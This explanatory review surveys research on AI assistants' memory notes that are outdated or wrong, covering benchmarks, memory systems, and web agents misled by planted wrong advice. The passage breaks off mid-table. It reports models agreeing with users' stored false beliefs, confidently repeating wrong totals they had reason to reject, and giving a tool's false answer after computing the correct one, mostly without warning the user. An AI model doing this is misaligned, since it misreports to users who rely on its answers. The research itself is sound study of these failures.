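The comparison between models needs some caution because Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the probes, and a smaller Gemini model graded the answers. The grader agreed with human judgments 95.8% of the time, so grading is unlikely to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's 24-point lead over the next model. But Gemini 3.1 Pro may have found questions in its own style easier.

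The generated histories also differ from real ones. Someone with a broken leg would probably mention it repeatedly, cancel plans and ask about crutches. The researchers removed unrelated chats that elaborated on either statement, so only one chat revealed the change. This controls the evidence the model sees, but it probably makes the change harder to notice than in real life. On the other hand, real changes can be gradual or involve several attributes at once, and STALE doesn't test those cases.

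### Finding the news and acting on it

LightMem was the best of the five existing memory systems in the study. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 17.8%, while the other four scored between 5.1% and 8.3%. Chao and colleagues examined the notes LightMem retrieved to find out why it still failed so often.

LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of direct and false-premise questions. Even when it did, it got 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the false-premise questions wrong. For everyday tasks, it retrieved the new evidence in 68% of cases, and 79% of those answers failed.

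When the new chat arrived, LightMem recalled three stored notes for comparison. These included the old evidence in 60.5% of cases, but the system flagged only 3.3% of those old notes for updating, so it kept both versions without marking either as out of date. The wording of the question also affected which version ranked first, because a request for a cycling route resembles the cycling chat much more than the chat about the leg. The old evidence ranked first for 84.5% of false-premise questions but only 25.5% of everyday tasks.

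Chao and colleagues also measured attention in the two Qwen3.5 models. Little attention ran from the new chat back to the old one, which suggests that the models did not reconcile the two chats while reading the history. On everyday tasks, correct answers tended to coincide with relatively more attention to the new chat. These are correlations from at most 20 cases per group, so they can't show that attention caused the correct answers.

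Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *MemSyco-Bench*. They checked answers on STALE and three other memory benchmarks and attributed most errors to failed retrieval. Depending on the benchmark, models answered wrongly without the necessary evidence in 47.4% to 66.1% of all cases, and wrongly despite having it in only 5.8% to 13.7%. By contrast, multiplying Chao's retrieval and failure rates for LightMem suggests that it had the new evidence but still failed on 43% of all direct questions, 77% of false-premise questions and 53% of tasks.

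The studies may have used different memory systems, and they defined successful retrieval differently. Chao and colleagues checked whether the new evidence appeared in the results, while Xiang and colleagues required enough evidence to support the reference answer. A shortened note about a doctor's visit might meet the first standard but not the second. Without a shared definition, neither set of figures shows how much improving retrieval would help.

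### Notes that are current but shouldn't decide the answer

MemSyco-Bench mostly tests a different problem. Xiang and colleagues ask whether stored notes can cause sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. In one example, the user had said that their school taught them the Great Wall is visible from space. The note may accurately record what the user said, but it shouldn't change the answer to a factual question.

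In a preliminary test, the researchers added a misleading note of this kind to factual questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of answers that followed the user's mistaken view rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

The full benchmark has five tasks. In three of them, a note should not determine the answer, because the question is factual, the note applies to a different situation, or better evidence contradicts it. For example, a model comparing laptop specifications shouldn't rank the user's favourite above a laptop with better ones. The fourth task, which is closest to STALE, tests whether the model follows an updated preference instead of the old one. The fifth tests whether the model still uses valid preferences when they should matter, so a model can't do well by ignoring every note.

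On the factual questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell 18.5 percentage points, from 49.1% without memory to 30.6% with the full earlier dialogue. Some of that drop may come from the much longer prompt. The preliminary test is better evidence that the misleading belief lowered accuracy, because that test added only a short note to the prompt.

### When the update is stated outright

Older benchmarks mostly make updates explicit. One of these is FactConsolidation, the source of the numbered statements that Poikarayil and colleagues used, though its full lists are much longer. It is part of MemoryAgentBench, a test of agent memory by Yuanzhe Hu, Yu Wang and Julian McAuley. In FactConsolidation, the model only has to find the matching facts and use the newest, without having to work out that a broken leg rules out cycling.

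Even this was difficult for the systems tested. Reddy and Challaram report the benchmark's published scores for lists of about 262,000 tokens. The best system that used retrieval or stored memory reached 54%, and GPT-4o reading the whole list reached 60%. When a question required chaining several facts, none of the 22 systems scored above 7%.

Poikarayil and colleagues also compared questions that had an older answer in the list with questions that didn't, to separate retrieval errors from errors in using the retrieved text. When Qwen2.5-7B received about four retrieved statements, it correctly answered all 26 questions without an older answer, but only 25.7% of the 74 questions with one. The newest statement was always in the retrieved text, so failed retrieval can't explain these errors. On a longer list of 2,310 facts, accuracy again fell when the model received more retrieved text, from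 69% to 58%.

Automatic scoring caused some errors here too. The program looked for the correct words within the answer, so it rejected "goalie" when the key had "goaltender". It also accepted the outdated answer "rugby union" because it contains the new answer, "rugby". A model judge might have caught both mistakes, but it could make others.

#### Splitting the decision into steps

Reddy and Challaram tried to make it easier to choose among facts after retrieval. In the direct version, GPT-4o-mini read ten retrieved facts and answered. In the two-step version, it first listed every fact that matched the question, and then either the model or a short program chose the newest one.

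| Method | Average over four list lengths | Longest list |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| List matches, then the model chooses | 76.0% | 82% |
| List matches, then a program chooses | 78.0% | 82% |

The program added only two points on average and none on the longest list. These results suggest that a model can track freshness quite well once it has a short list of matching facts, although an earlier version of the paper was titled *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*. The gain from listing matches is less certain than it looks because the direct version also used a different prompt and a more random setting for generating text.

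The two-step method didn't help on LongMemEval, Di Wu and colleagues' 2024 benchmark of questions about long chat histories. It got 26 of 45 questions about updated information right, while the direct method got 29, a difference that could be due to chance. One question asked for the user's previous status, so choosing the newest statement gave the wrong answer. Three others needed a yes or no, but the two-step method returned the supporting fact.

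A rule that picks the newest match wouldn't help the cyclist either. The newest statement about commuting is still the one about the bike.

### Settling conflicts in the store

#### Marking old notes when news arrives

CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, tries to resolve the conflict before anyone asks a question. When a new chat arrives, it extracts possible changes to the user's circumstances. It then searches for old notes on the same attribute and on others the change might affect, so news of a broken leg can lead to the note about cycling. A language model decides whether to keep each old note, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. The system answers questions from active notes, treats stale ones as history and blocks any premise that depends on them.

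With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through better answers to direct and false-premise questions. It passed only 32% of everyday tasks involving a change in the same attribute, though it recognised 91% of such changes when asked directly. It passed 43% when the change was in a linked attribute. Both results were well below those of Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system, so better records alone don't make a weaker model good at planning.

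CUPMem also depends on a fixed list of user attributes, and its rule for blocking false premises closely matches one of the three probes. It costs about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. The benchmark's creators designed and tested CUPMem themselves, so results on real conversations would be more convincing.

#### Following dependencies between notes

A store could also record which notes depend on which. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an idea from the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that withdrew a conclusion when one of its premises failed. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, PACMI marks the Sydney note as superseded and follows recorded links to the notes that relied on it. A claim that the old note supported gets the status "needs verification", and a decision based on that claim becomes "historical only". PACMI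 deletes nothing, so the assistant can still answer questions about Sydney.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 cases with three questions each. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, and the best alternative made 29. The entire difference came from the 100 questions with a false premise. When the researchers removed the part of PACMI that detects false premises and adds the correct fact to the prompt, errors on those questions rose from 3 to 50.

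There is much less evidence that following the links helps. Without that step, errors over all 300 questions rose from 3 to 11, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.057). A benefit would have been hard to detect, since each case had only six old notes and the model usually saw the new evidence anyway. Wang and colleagues also supplied the links themselves. A real assistant would have to work out that a restaurant suggestion depended on living in Sydney, a problem they leave open.

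Their comparison does support keeping old notes. A system in which a language model rewrote notes in place had often overwritten the earlier value, and it answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, compared with 100% for PACMI.

#### When an old store is worse than none

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outdated notes can make an agent with memory do worse than one without. In the main test, an agent had to choose a tool for each task. Its store recorded which tool had worked, and then the researchers changed the correct tool without telling the agent. After a full reversal, the agent succeeded 21.0% of the time with an append-only store, which never removes anything, compared with 30.9% without memory. With the TEPA system, which withdraws notes after repeated contradictions and archives them, it succeeded 95.0% of the time.

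The result is real but easy to misread, because a fixed program chose the actions instead of a language model. It shows what happens to an agent designed to use its stored experience, and says nothing about how often a model would follow an outdated note. Zhou and colleagues give a simple condition for when memory does net harm:

$$\xi\eta > b$$

Here $\xi$ is the probability that the store retrieves a stale note, $\eta$ is the probability that the agent then follows it, and $b$ is the benefit from notes that are still correct. If the store retrieves a stale note 60% of the time and the agent follows it half the time, the loss is 30 percentage points. Memory then does net harm unless correct notes add at least that much. In effect, the fixed program determined $\eta$, which the experiments with language models try to measure.

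A simpler store that overwrites old entries also scored 21.0% after the reversal. In this test, it recorded only successful actions, so the old tool stayed in the store until the agent happened to succeed with another one.

Zhou and colleagues did use a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for FactConsolidation. On the shortest lists, accuracy was 58.3% with the append-only store and 89.0% with TEPA. Overwriting each old fact with the newest one also gave 89.0%, so TEPA did no better there than this simpler method. They report no score without memory, so this test can't show whether memory did net harm. On the longest lists, TEPA scored zero and the append-only store 35%, so withdrawing notes can also do worse than leaving them all in place.

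TEPA's rules for withdrawing a note show why the cyclist would still be a problem. If $s$ outcomes have supported a note and $f$ have contradicted it, TEPA estimates its reliability as

$$q = \frac{s + 1}{s + f + 2}$$

and withdraws the note when $q$ falls below 0.3, after at least five outcomes. A note with ten successes would need 25 contradictions. A second rule reacts faster by withdrawing a note when fewer than 34% of its recent outcomes were successes, once there have been at least three. But both rules count only evidence filed under the same key, which is the label for what a note is about. If the broken leg goes under health and the bike under commuting, the injury never counts against the cycling note. The assistant would keep suggesting the bike until enough of those suggestions had failed.

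## Whether a model can recompute an answer from what its notes kept

When a stored result such as the total of a bill is wrong, a model can recompute it only if the note also kept the information used to work it out. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested this with small shopping problems and logic puzzles whose answers a program can check.

### A total without its items

In one problem, a shopper buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, for a total of $28 plus $18, or $46. A false remark early in the conversation gives the pens subtotal as $27, so the model concludes the total is $55. Up to eight more turns reuse the wrong figure. The software then reduces the conversation to a short note, and a new session starts with only that note. The user says the pens subtotal is wrong and asks for the corrected total.

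If the note kept the items, the model can multiply 9 by $2, add the notebooks and get $46. If it kept only the $55 total, the model can't apply the correction, because many combinations of notebooks and pens add up to $55. Adding the $27 pens subtotal to the note wouldn't be enough, because the model could deduce that the notebooks cost $28 but would still have no price or count for the pens.

Kwon's reclaim rate is the share of such corrections that lead to the true answer:

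$$RR = P(\text{new answer is true} \mid \text{the model had settled on a wrong one})$$

The experiment compared three ways of writing the note:

- A conclusion-only note keeps the wrong total and drops the items.
- A source-first note keeps the items and drops the total.
- A padded note keeps the wrong total and adds neutral filler until it is at least as long as the source-first note.

The padded note rules out the possibility that source-first notes do better only because a list of items is longer than a single total. The table shows reclaim rates under the heaviest compression.

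| Problems and model | Conclusion only | Conclusion padded | Source first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Shopping, Grok 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Logic, Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 9% | 79% |
| Logic, Grok 4.3 | 50% | 50% | 96% |

Filler made almost no difference, so the gain came from the items.

### Wrong answers where an empty note led to none

The zeros in the shopping rows follow from the design, as Kwon acknowledges. No model can add up prices it doesn't have. The experiment was needed to show how a model responds when it can't recover the answer, so Kwon compared the conclusion-only note with an empty one that held neither items nor total. The last column of the table is the product of two of Kwon's figures.

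| Model | Wrong answers, empty note | Wrong answers, note with wrong total | Answers repeating that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 3% | 86% | 39% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 57% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54% | 93% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Four of the eight models gave more wrong answers with the wrong total than with an empty note. The paper's summary is that a model repeats the stale value when it would have abstained with an empty memory, which fits Grok best. DeepSeek and Qwen mostly produced new wrong totals, and Qwen guessed more than half the time even with an empty note. GPT-4o mini's wrong-answer rate rose from zero to 29% when it generated text with more randomness, according to a footnote.

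Accuracy was zero with either note, so the wrong total did no damage by the measure of net harm used so far. But a score based only on correct answers misses the harm of replacing an admission of ignorance with a confident error. Because all the stored totals in this test were wrong, the result does not justify discarding every stored conclusion.

Whether a model abstains also depends on the task. Kwon ran a similar test on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about restaurants and travel, and put a false booking time in the note. Opus, which had always abstained on the shopping problems, gave the false time on its answer line in 49% of cases. It marked the time as unverified in all of them, but a program that reads only the time would miss the warning. With an empty note, Opus never gave a wrong time.

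### When the software requires an answer

A model can abstain only if the software accepts a non-answer. Kwon repeated the shopping test with an answer field that required a number. Sonnet and Grok gave the stored wrong total every time, Opus 85% of the time, GPT-4o mini 81%, GPT-5.4 72% and Llama 49%. The user had just told the models that part of this total was wrong, so it was the one number they had good reason to rule out. When the note was empty, no model's forced guess matched that total.

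When the note was empty, Sonnet still refused to invent a number on half of the problems. A stored total seems to have made it more likely to fill in the field. When the field allowed "INSUFFICIENT" as an answer, Grok's wrong answers fell from 57% to zero, but Llama's rose from 17% to 48%, perhaps because Llama had hedged more in its free-text replies.

Kwon also used τ-bench, a benchmark that scores customer-service agents by comparing the shop's final database with the correct one. The test covered 12 retail cases in which a customer exchanges or changes one item. The source was the customer's requested options, and the conclusion was the exchange the agent had chosen. Across eight models, a correction led to the right action 76% of the time with source-first notes, 6% with conclusion-only notes, 4% with padded notes and 3% with empty notes. With source-first notes, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached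 only 26%, while GPT-5.4, Grok and a 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 100%.

Kwon then required the agent to act after reading a note that kept only the conclusion. When the agent could transfer the customer to a person, GPT-5.4, Opus, Grok and Gemini did so in 85% to 100% of cases, while GPT-4o mini and three Llama models made a wrong exchange in 78% to 96%. Without the transfer option, Grok made a wrong exchange in 92% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 79%, Gemini in 47% and Opus in 4%. Opus refused to act in at least 75% of cases.

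Twelve cases are too few to rank the models, but removing the transfer option had a large effect. The benchmark doesn't show that a bad note is worse than none. The smallest Llama made a wrong exchange 92% of the time with an empty note, and no model repeated the old item's identification number.

### What a stronger model can and can't recover

A stronger model should help most when a note keeps part of the source and the model has to infer the rest. If the note has lost every input, a stronger model has no more to work with than a weak one, and if the note has all the inputs and the sum is easy, a weak model can do it too. Kwon calls this pattern an inverted U.

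The main evidence that a model can recompute an answer from a partial note is weaker than Kwon's paper suggests. Kwon put longer and longer shopping lists into a note of fixed length and found that Opus's lead over Llama peaked at 46 percentage points, "where the source is partial". But that gap matches the result for a 14-item list, and the note held all 14 items. Llama added them correctly 54% of the time and Opus 100%. When the note held 15 of 16 items, both scored zero, because an exact total can't be inferred from most of its parts. So this test shows that Opus is better at adding long lists.

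The logic puzzles support the idea better because their conclusion-only notes kept a damaged clue that still narrowed the options. Grok recovered the answer in 42% to 50% of cases, compared with 12% with only a list of possible answers. Llama recovered it in 5% to 16% of cases, no better than its 17% with the list alone.

### Memory software that drops the source

Kwon also ran three existing memory tools on the same constructed conversations, using Llama 3.1 8B wherever a tool needed a model to write notes. They lost the items in different ways:

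- LangChain's running summary often kept the conclusion and left out the items.
- Mem0, which extracts facts and stores them for retrieval, kept the items but added an average of 38 numbers that weren't in the conversation. Some were correct calculations and others were inventions. Even Opus recovered only 11% of the shopping totals.
- A basic retrieval system searched for text resembling the correction and found turns that discussed the wrong total. Searching for the original items instead raised recovery only from 6% to 9%, a difference that could be chance, because the conversation stated the items once and repeated the total many times.

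A source-first prompt, which tells the model writing the note to keep the inputs and leave out the conclusion, did better than LangChain's summary on shopping problems by 18 to 32 points, depending on which model read the note. The two were about equal on logic puzzles. Much of the summary's weakness came from the model that wrote it. In a smaller comparison, replacing Llama with Sonnet as the writer raised the summary's recovery rate from 38% to 88%. When Sonnet both wrote and read the notes, the summary reached 91% and the source-first prompt reached 100%. Mem0 didn't improve with a better writing model, and it added even more numbers.

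### When keeping the source fails

A source-first note works only if the source fits within the length limit. Kwon's notes could hold about 5 items in 300 characters and about 14 in 600. Irrelevant items can also crowd out relevant ones. When Kwon mixed four purchases with eight products that the shopper had considered but not bought, a note that listed everything in order lost some of the purchases, and recovery fell to zero.

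These failures are hard to notice because the model adds up whatever items are left in the note. Opus gave a partial total without warning in all 96 trials with an incomplete list. Adding a line stating how many of the original items the note contained made Opus point out the gap or abstain in 94 of 96 trials. Llama did so in only 6. A more dependable safeguard is to recompute the answer from the shortened note before discarding the full conversation, and flag the note if the two results differ. This caught every incomplete list in the test. It can't catch an error in the original items, such as a misread price, because both calculations would use the same wrong number.

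The limit takes effect sooner when notes are compressed repeatedly. In another test, the model added one purchase at a time to a running total, and each step received only the note from the step before. With conclusion-only notes, an error in the first of eight steps left about seven of the eight totals wrong. With source-first notes, the final total could still be corrected after one or two steps, but by eight steps the list of purchases no longer fit in the note and no final totals were corrected.

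Someone can also back up a false correction with an invented calculation. When this happened, Llama kept the true total in 27% of cases, even though the items were in its note. Sonnet kept it in 90% of cases and Opus in all of them. Many conclusions also don't come from a short list of inputs that a note could keep. For example, an assistant that judged a job offer to be a bad fit after 40 messages can't store its reasons as simply as it could store four prices.

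### Does a model recompute when it could copy?

Most of Kwon's comparisons remove either the answer or the inputs. Real notes often contain both, so the model can either recompute the total or repeat it. When the note held the items and the wrong total, Llama recovered the true total 95% of the time, and Sonnet and Opus always did. When the note also repeated the false pens subtotal, Llama recovered 61% to 85% of the totals. In another test, GPT-4o mini read summaries of longer sessions. When the summary kept the rule needed for the calculation, often beside the wrong conclusion, the model recovered the answer 58% of the time.

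In all these tests, though, the user had said that something was wrong. The tests show how well a model recomputes after a complaint, but not whether it would check a stored total without one.

#### False results from a calculator

Studies of faulty tools come closer to testing whether a model can recompute an answer. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave models simple arithmetic problems with a calculator's wrong answer in the prompt, such as 21 for (2 + 3) × 5. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 answered 46% correctly and GPT-4 86%. Warning the models that the tool could be wrong and asking them to verify its output raised GPT-3.5 to 81% and GPT-4 to 89%. GPT-3.5 could evidently solve many of the problems for which it had been copying the wrong answer.

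Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 newer models on 300 calculations. The models wrote code, a tool ran it, and the researchers' program then multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. Without the tool, the models were right 85% of the time on average. On problems that a model could solve alone, it gave the false result 33.5% of the time, with rates from 4.7% for Muse Glimmer to 60.2% for GPT-5.4 nano. When the false result kept the right sign, the models accepted it about half the time.

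Accepting the result isn't always unreasonable, because code rarely gets arithmetic wrong. GPT-5.4 mini solved 93% of the problems alone. Suppose that a code tool is wrong once in a thousand runs and that its errors are independent of the model's. When the two disagree, the odds that the tool is right are

$$\frac{0.999 \times 0.07}{0.001 \times 0.93} \approx 75$$

to one. This defence fails when a result is impossible, such as a negative product of two positive numbers. It also doesn't extend to a total in an old note, which may be the model's own earlier mistake.

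In many cases, the models recomputed the right answer but then gave the tool's wrong one. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs that ended with the tool's false number. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of those runs and included the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across the calculation and web-search tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user.

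Telling six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced their acceptance of false results from 40.2% to 30.4%, with no loss of accuracy when the tool was right. The instruction's effect was limited because the program altered each problem's results by the same factor on every call, so rerunning the same code gave the same false number. A model could expose the fault only by testing a calculation whose answer it already knew.

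*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that agents given persistently misleading tool results did worse than agents given no feedback, which is net harm in the same sense as for notes. Checking can also go wrong if the model uses the wrong tool. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), none of the tested models worked out that a situation was physically impossible. Some called a verification tool that checked only the timing, then reported full confidence.

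#### Where the number comes from

Yang and colleagues found that the six models accepted the same false number 40.2% of the time as a tool result, but only 1.8% when the user supplied it and 3.8% when it appeared under a context heading. They caution that these conditions also differed in tool access and interaction structure. Models in the tool condition were told to use the tool, so some of the difference may come from following that instruction.

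This matters for notes because memory systems present them differently. Anthropic's memory tool returns a note as a tool result, while other systems place it directly in the prompt. If the tool format causes the difference, a model might copy a stored total that arrives as a tool result but recompute one that appears in the prompt. Hu and Ramachandran's comparison of memories, documents and messages doesn't show whether this happens, because it used fixed text and values that the model couldn't derive.

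Whether a model corrects an error may also depend on who wrote it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models correct an error in their own output as readily as the same error from outside. According to a summary in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), 14 open models failed to correct their own errors 64.5% of the time on average, and adding the word "Wait" after the error cut that rate by 89.3%. A saved note falls between the two cases because the model may have written it but gets it back as outside text, which could make its errors easier to catch.

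#### Recomputing can also be the mistake

A model that always preferred its own calculation would do badly too. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models trained to use code while solving maths problems. In one case, the code correctly gave the square of a distance as 17, but the model answered 18, based on its own reasoning. For every model and problem set they examined, at least 15% of errors occurred because the model ignored a correct result from the code.

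That figure covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often these models were right to overrule their tools. Their training also differed from that of the models in Yang's test. Still, accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points when Xu and colleagues used the model's confidence in its code to decide whether to tell it to accept the result or think again. That confidence evidently contained some information about when to trust the code, which the models weren't using.

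There is little evidence on saved notes themselves. A direct test would give a model the notebooks, the pens and a stored total of $55, then ask for the total without hinting at an error. The stored total would have to be wrong in some trials, because a model that answers $46 when its note contains $46 could be copying or recomputing. Kwon's corrections hint at the error, and the calculator studies use fresh tool results instead of notes from an earlier session.

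## Agents acting over many steps on remembered advice

A wrong note about a departure gate leads to one wrong answer, which the user can see and correct. An agent working through a website can act on a wrong note long before anyone sees a result. The note leads it to click a different link, and it then chooses its next action from the page that opens. Even if it stops following the note at that point, it has to find its way back, and it may already have submitted a form it can't withdraw.

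The note often stays in the context for the whole task, so the agent also has many chances to follow it. If an agent had a 10% chance of acting on a note at each step, independently of the other steps, it would have a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of doing so at least once over seven steps and a 79% chance over fifteen.

*The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) divides this process into three parts. Entry is the first action that the note changes, propagation is the effect on later actions, and recovery is the agent's return to a correct course.

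### The same task with and without a note

Chen and colleagues first used WebArena, a benchmark in which agents do tasks on websites that researchers run themselves, including a shop and a forum. The agent did each task once without a note, then again from the same starting state with one. The models always chose their most probable output, so nearly any difference between the two runs came from the note.

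In one task, the agent had to add a product review. The helpful note recommended opening the product's page and clicking "Write a Review". The wrong note recommended the "My Reviews" section of the account dashboard and warned that the form on the product page often failed to load. A third note, about changing a shipping address, controlled for the effect of extra text. Unlike ordinary outdated notes, the wrong notes had never been correct, and they advised against the correct route.

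Each note appeared at the first step only, at every step, or only after the first few actions. Showing a wrong note at every step lowered the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B by 20.8 percentage points, about 2.4 times the loss from showing it once. Late notes had little effect, probably because the agent had already chosen an approach. Half of the WebArena runs took about seven steps or fewer.

### What following the note costs

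The compliance rate is the share of tasks in which the agent's first action carries out the start of the wrong advice. Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the tested models, judged this by comparing the action with the agent's first action without the note. Damage per compliance is the average loss on the tasks where the agent complied:

$$\text{DPC} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\left(y_i^0 - y_i^c\right)$$

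Here $C$ is the set of those tasks, $y_i^0$ is 1 if the agent solved task $i$ without a note and 0 if it didn't, and $y_i^c$ is the same score with the wrong note.

Qwen3.5-27B complied on 51 of 77 tasks (66%). It solved 25 of those 51 without a note (49.0%) and 12 with the wrong note (23.5%), a loss of 13 tasks, or 25.5 percentage points. The table shows results for all five models on the tasks where each complied. Its last column divides the loss by the success rate without a note.

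| Model | Compliance rate | Success without note | Success with wrong note | Loss in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% | 2.1 | 9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% | 7.1 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% | 9.4 | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% | 18.5 | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% | 25.5 | 52% |

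Compliance was similar in every model, from 63% to 72%, but the loss varied widely. Only the losses of Gemini and Qwen3.5-27B were statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Do stronger models lose more?

Chen and colleagues conclude that agents follow remembered advice at similar rates and then drop to a similarly low success rate, so stronger agents lose more. Part of the difference arises because weaker models have fewer successes to lose, but that doesn't explain why Qwen3.5-27B lost half of its successes while the smallest Gemma lost less than a tenth. The model family may also matter, since Gemma 4 26B started well above Qwen3.5-9B and still lost less.

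The choice of tasks makes all these losses look larger than they would be in general use. The 77 tasks come from a pool of 684, and the researchers kept a task only if showing an early note, helpful or wrong, changed the outcome for at least one of the two Qwen models. Selecting on Qwen's results may also have made Qwen look more sensitive to notes than Gemma or Gemini. When the researchers instead retrieved automatically generated notes for all 684 tasks, success fell by 1.9 points for Qwen3.5-9B and rose by 1.7 for Qwen3.5-27B.

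To avoid this selection, Chen and colleagues built MemTrapBench, a set of 231 browser tasks with a median length of 15 steps. (An unrelated benchmark, also called *MemTrapBench* (2026), studies how memories distort reasoning.) In one task, the agent must choose where a refund should go before issuing it, but the wrong note's advice is to click the prominent orange "Refund" button straight away. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the tasks and notes, and the researchers reviewed them. The table gives success rates with each note shown at every step.

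| Model | No note | Wrong note | Helpful note | Share of successes lost to wrong note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | 1.3% | 36.4% | 88% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | 1.3% | 42.0% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | 1.3% | 53.2% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9% | 6.9% | 62.3% | 79% |

On this benchmark, stronger models lost more points almost entirely because they had more successes to lose. The three open models each solved only 3 of the 231 tasks with the wrong note, so they lost nearly all the successes they had without it. Gemini lost the most points, 26.0, but the smallest share of its successes. Wrong notes still cause more failures in a stronger agent, but these results don't show that it relies on notes more. The pattern also doesn't hold for every kind of note. With retrieved notes on 611 WebArena tasks, Gemma 3 27B lost 3.4 points and Qwen3.5-27B gained 1.7.

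Helpful notes raised success on MemTrapBench by 25 to 31 points, while unrelated notes changed it by less than 3. Much of the benefit came from one group of tasks in which the note supplied a value the agent needed. Success in that group rose by 58 to 74 points, compared with 16 to 18 for Qwen3.5-27B in the other groups. On the selected WebArena tasks, a helpful note shown throughout raised Qwen3.5-27B's success by only 1.3 points.

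A wrong note did less harm when it named buttons that weren't on the page. On 32 of the MemTrapBench tasks, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 40.6% of the time with such notes, compared with 12.5% with the usual wrong notes. Stale advice about a site whose layout hasn't changed would not contain this clue that the advice is wrong.

Moving the wrong note from the system prompt (where developers put standing instructions) to the end of the page text changed the loss by at most half a point. With helpful notes, the same move cut Qwen3.5-27B's gain from 30.7 points to 14.7.

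### Getting back on course

Chen and colleagues counted an agent as recovering if its actions diverged from those it took without a note and later matched them again. When a wrong note was shown throughout the WebArena tasks, the Qwen models recovered in about 13% of the runs that had diverged, and the Gemma models in about 31%. On MemTrapBench, agents recovered in 45% to 61% of runs but solved almost none of the tasks. The researchers attribute this to early mistakes, such as submitting the wrong form, that often can't be undone.

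A weakness of the measure is that most no-note runs on MemTrapBench failed, so an agent could count as having "recovered" by returning to a course that would have failed anyway.

In one group of tasks, the page corrected the agent. For example, the wrong note described the label menu as optional, but the page returned an error if the agent tried to close an issue without choosing a label. Qwen3.5-27B solved 25.0% of these tasks without a note and Gemini solved 23.2%, but neither solved any with the wrong note.

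An agent also has to remember a correction. *AMBER* (2026) compares web agents that keep rewriting their memory with agents that only add to it. The rewritten memory still contained the website's error message in 26% of runs after two steps and in less than 1% after five. Agents that rewrote their memory repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to it.

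Chen and colleagues argue that wrong notes do this much damage only when a task is fairly long. On MiniWoB++, a benchmark whose tasks take two or three steps, wrong notes changed success rates by between −2.9 and +3.9 points. But Qwen3.5-27B's success rate fell about as much on seven-step WebArena tasks as on fifteen-step MemTrapBench tasks. The three benchmarks also differ in ways other than task length.

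### A warning, or a note held back

For Qwen3.5-27B on MemTrapBench, adding a "verify before acting" warning to the note reduced the damage from wrong notes by 17.2 points and the gain from helpful notes by 11.0 points. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the agent becoming less willing to follow any note, rather than better at telling good notes from bad.

Whether the warning is worth adding depends on how many notes are wrong. If that share is $q$, and the remaining notes are as useful as the helpful ones in the test, the warning pays off when

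$$17.2\,q > 11.0\,(1 - q)$$

which means when more than 39% of notes are wrong. If 26% were wrong, the warning would lower average success by about 3.7 points. It would therefore make things worse for an assistant with mostly good notes, unless the mistakes it prevented were unusually costly.

The researchers also tried withholding the note until the agent had failed once. On the selected WebArena tasks, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 40.3% of the time without notes, 41.6% when it always had the helpful note and 50.6% when it got the note only for a second attempt. On MemTrapBench, delaying the note gained about one task in 231 over always showing it. Qwen3.5-9B did worse there with the delayed note, at 30.5% compared with 36.4%, although the delayed-note result was missing a few tasks.

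A second attempt without a note raised Qwen3.5-27B's success on MemTrapBench only from 22.5% to 25.1%, so most of the improvement with a note came from its content. The test used only helpful notes, but the method should also limit the harm from wrong ones, because the agent never gets a note for a task it can solve alone. The method only works if the agent finds out that it failed and can start again, which rules out tasks such as sending an email.

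### An old map beside the current one

Wrong advice about a website can be hard to refute from the page on the screen. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, avoided this problem by using FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice and dies if it steps into a hole. The agent had 64 notes, one for each square, such as "SAFE at (2,5)". The researchers then turned some ice into holes and some holes into ice, which made about 14% of the notes stale. At every step, the prompt contained the complete current grid, so the agent could check its notes against it.

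The table shows how often each model died when the changes were clustered. For the last column, the model first checked the notes against the grid in batches of ten, and the software removed the notes that the model judged stale.

| Model | No notes | All notes | Notes checked first |
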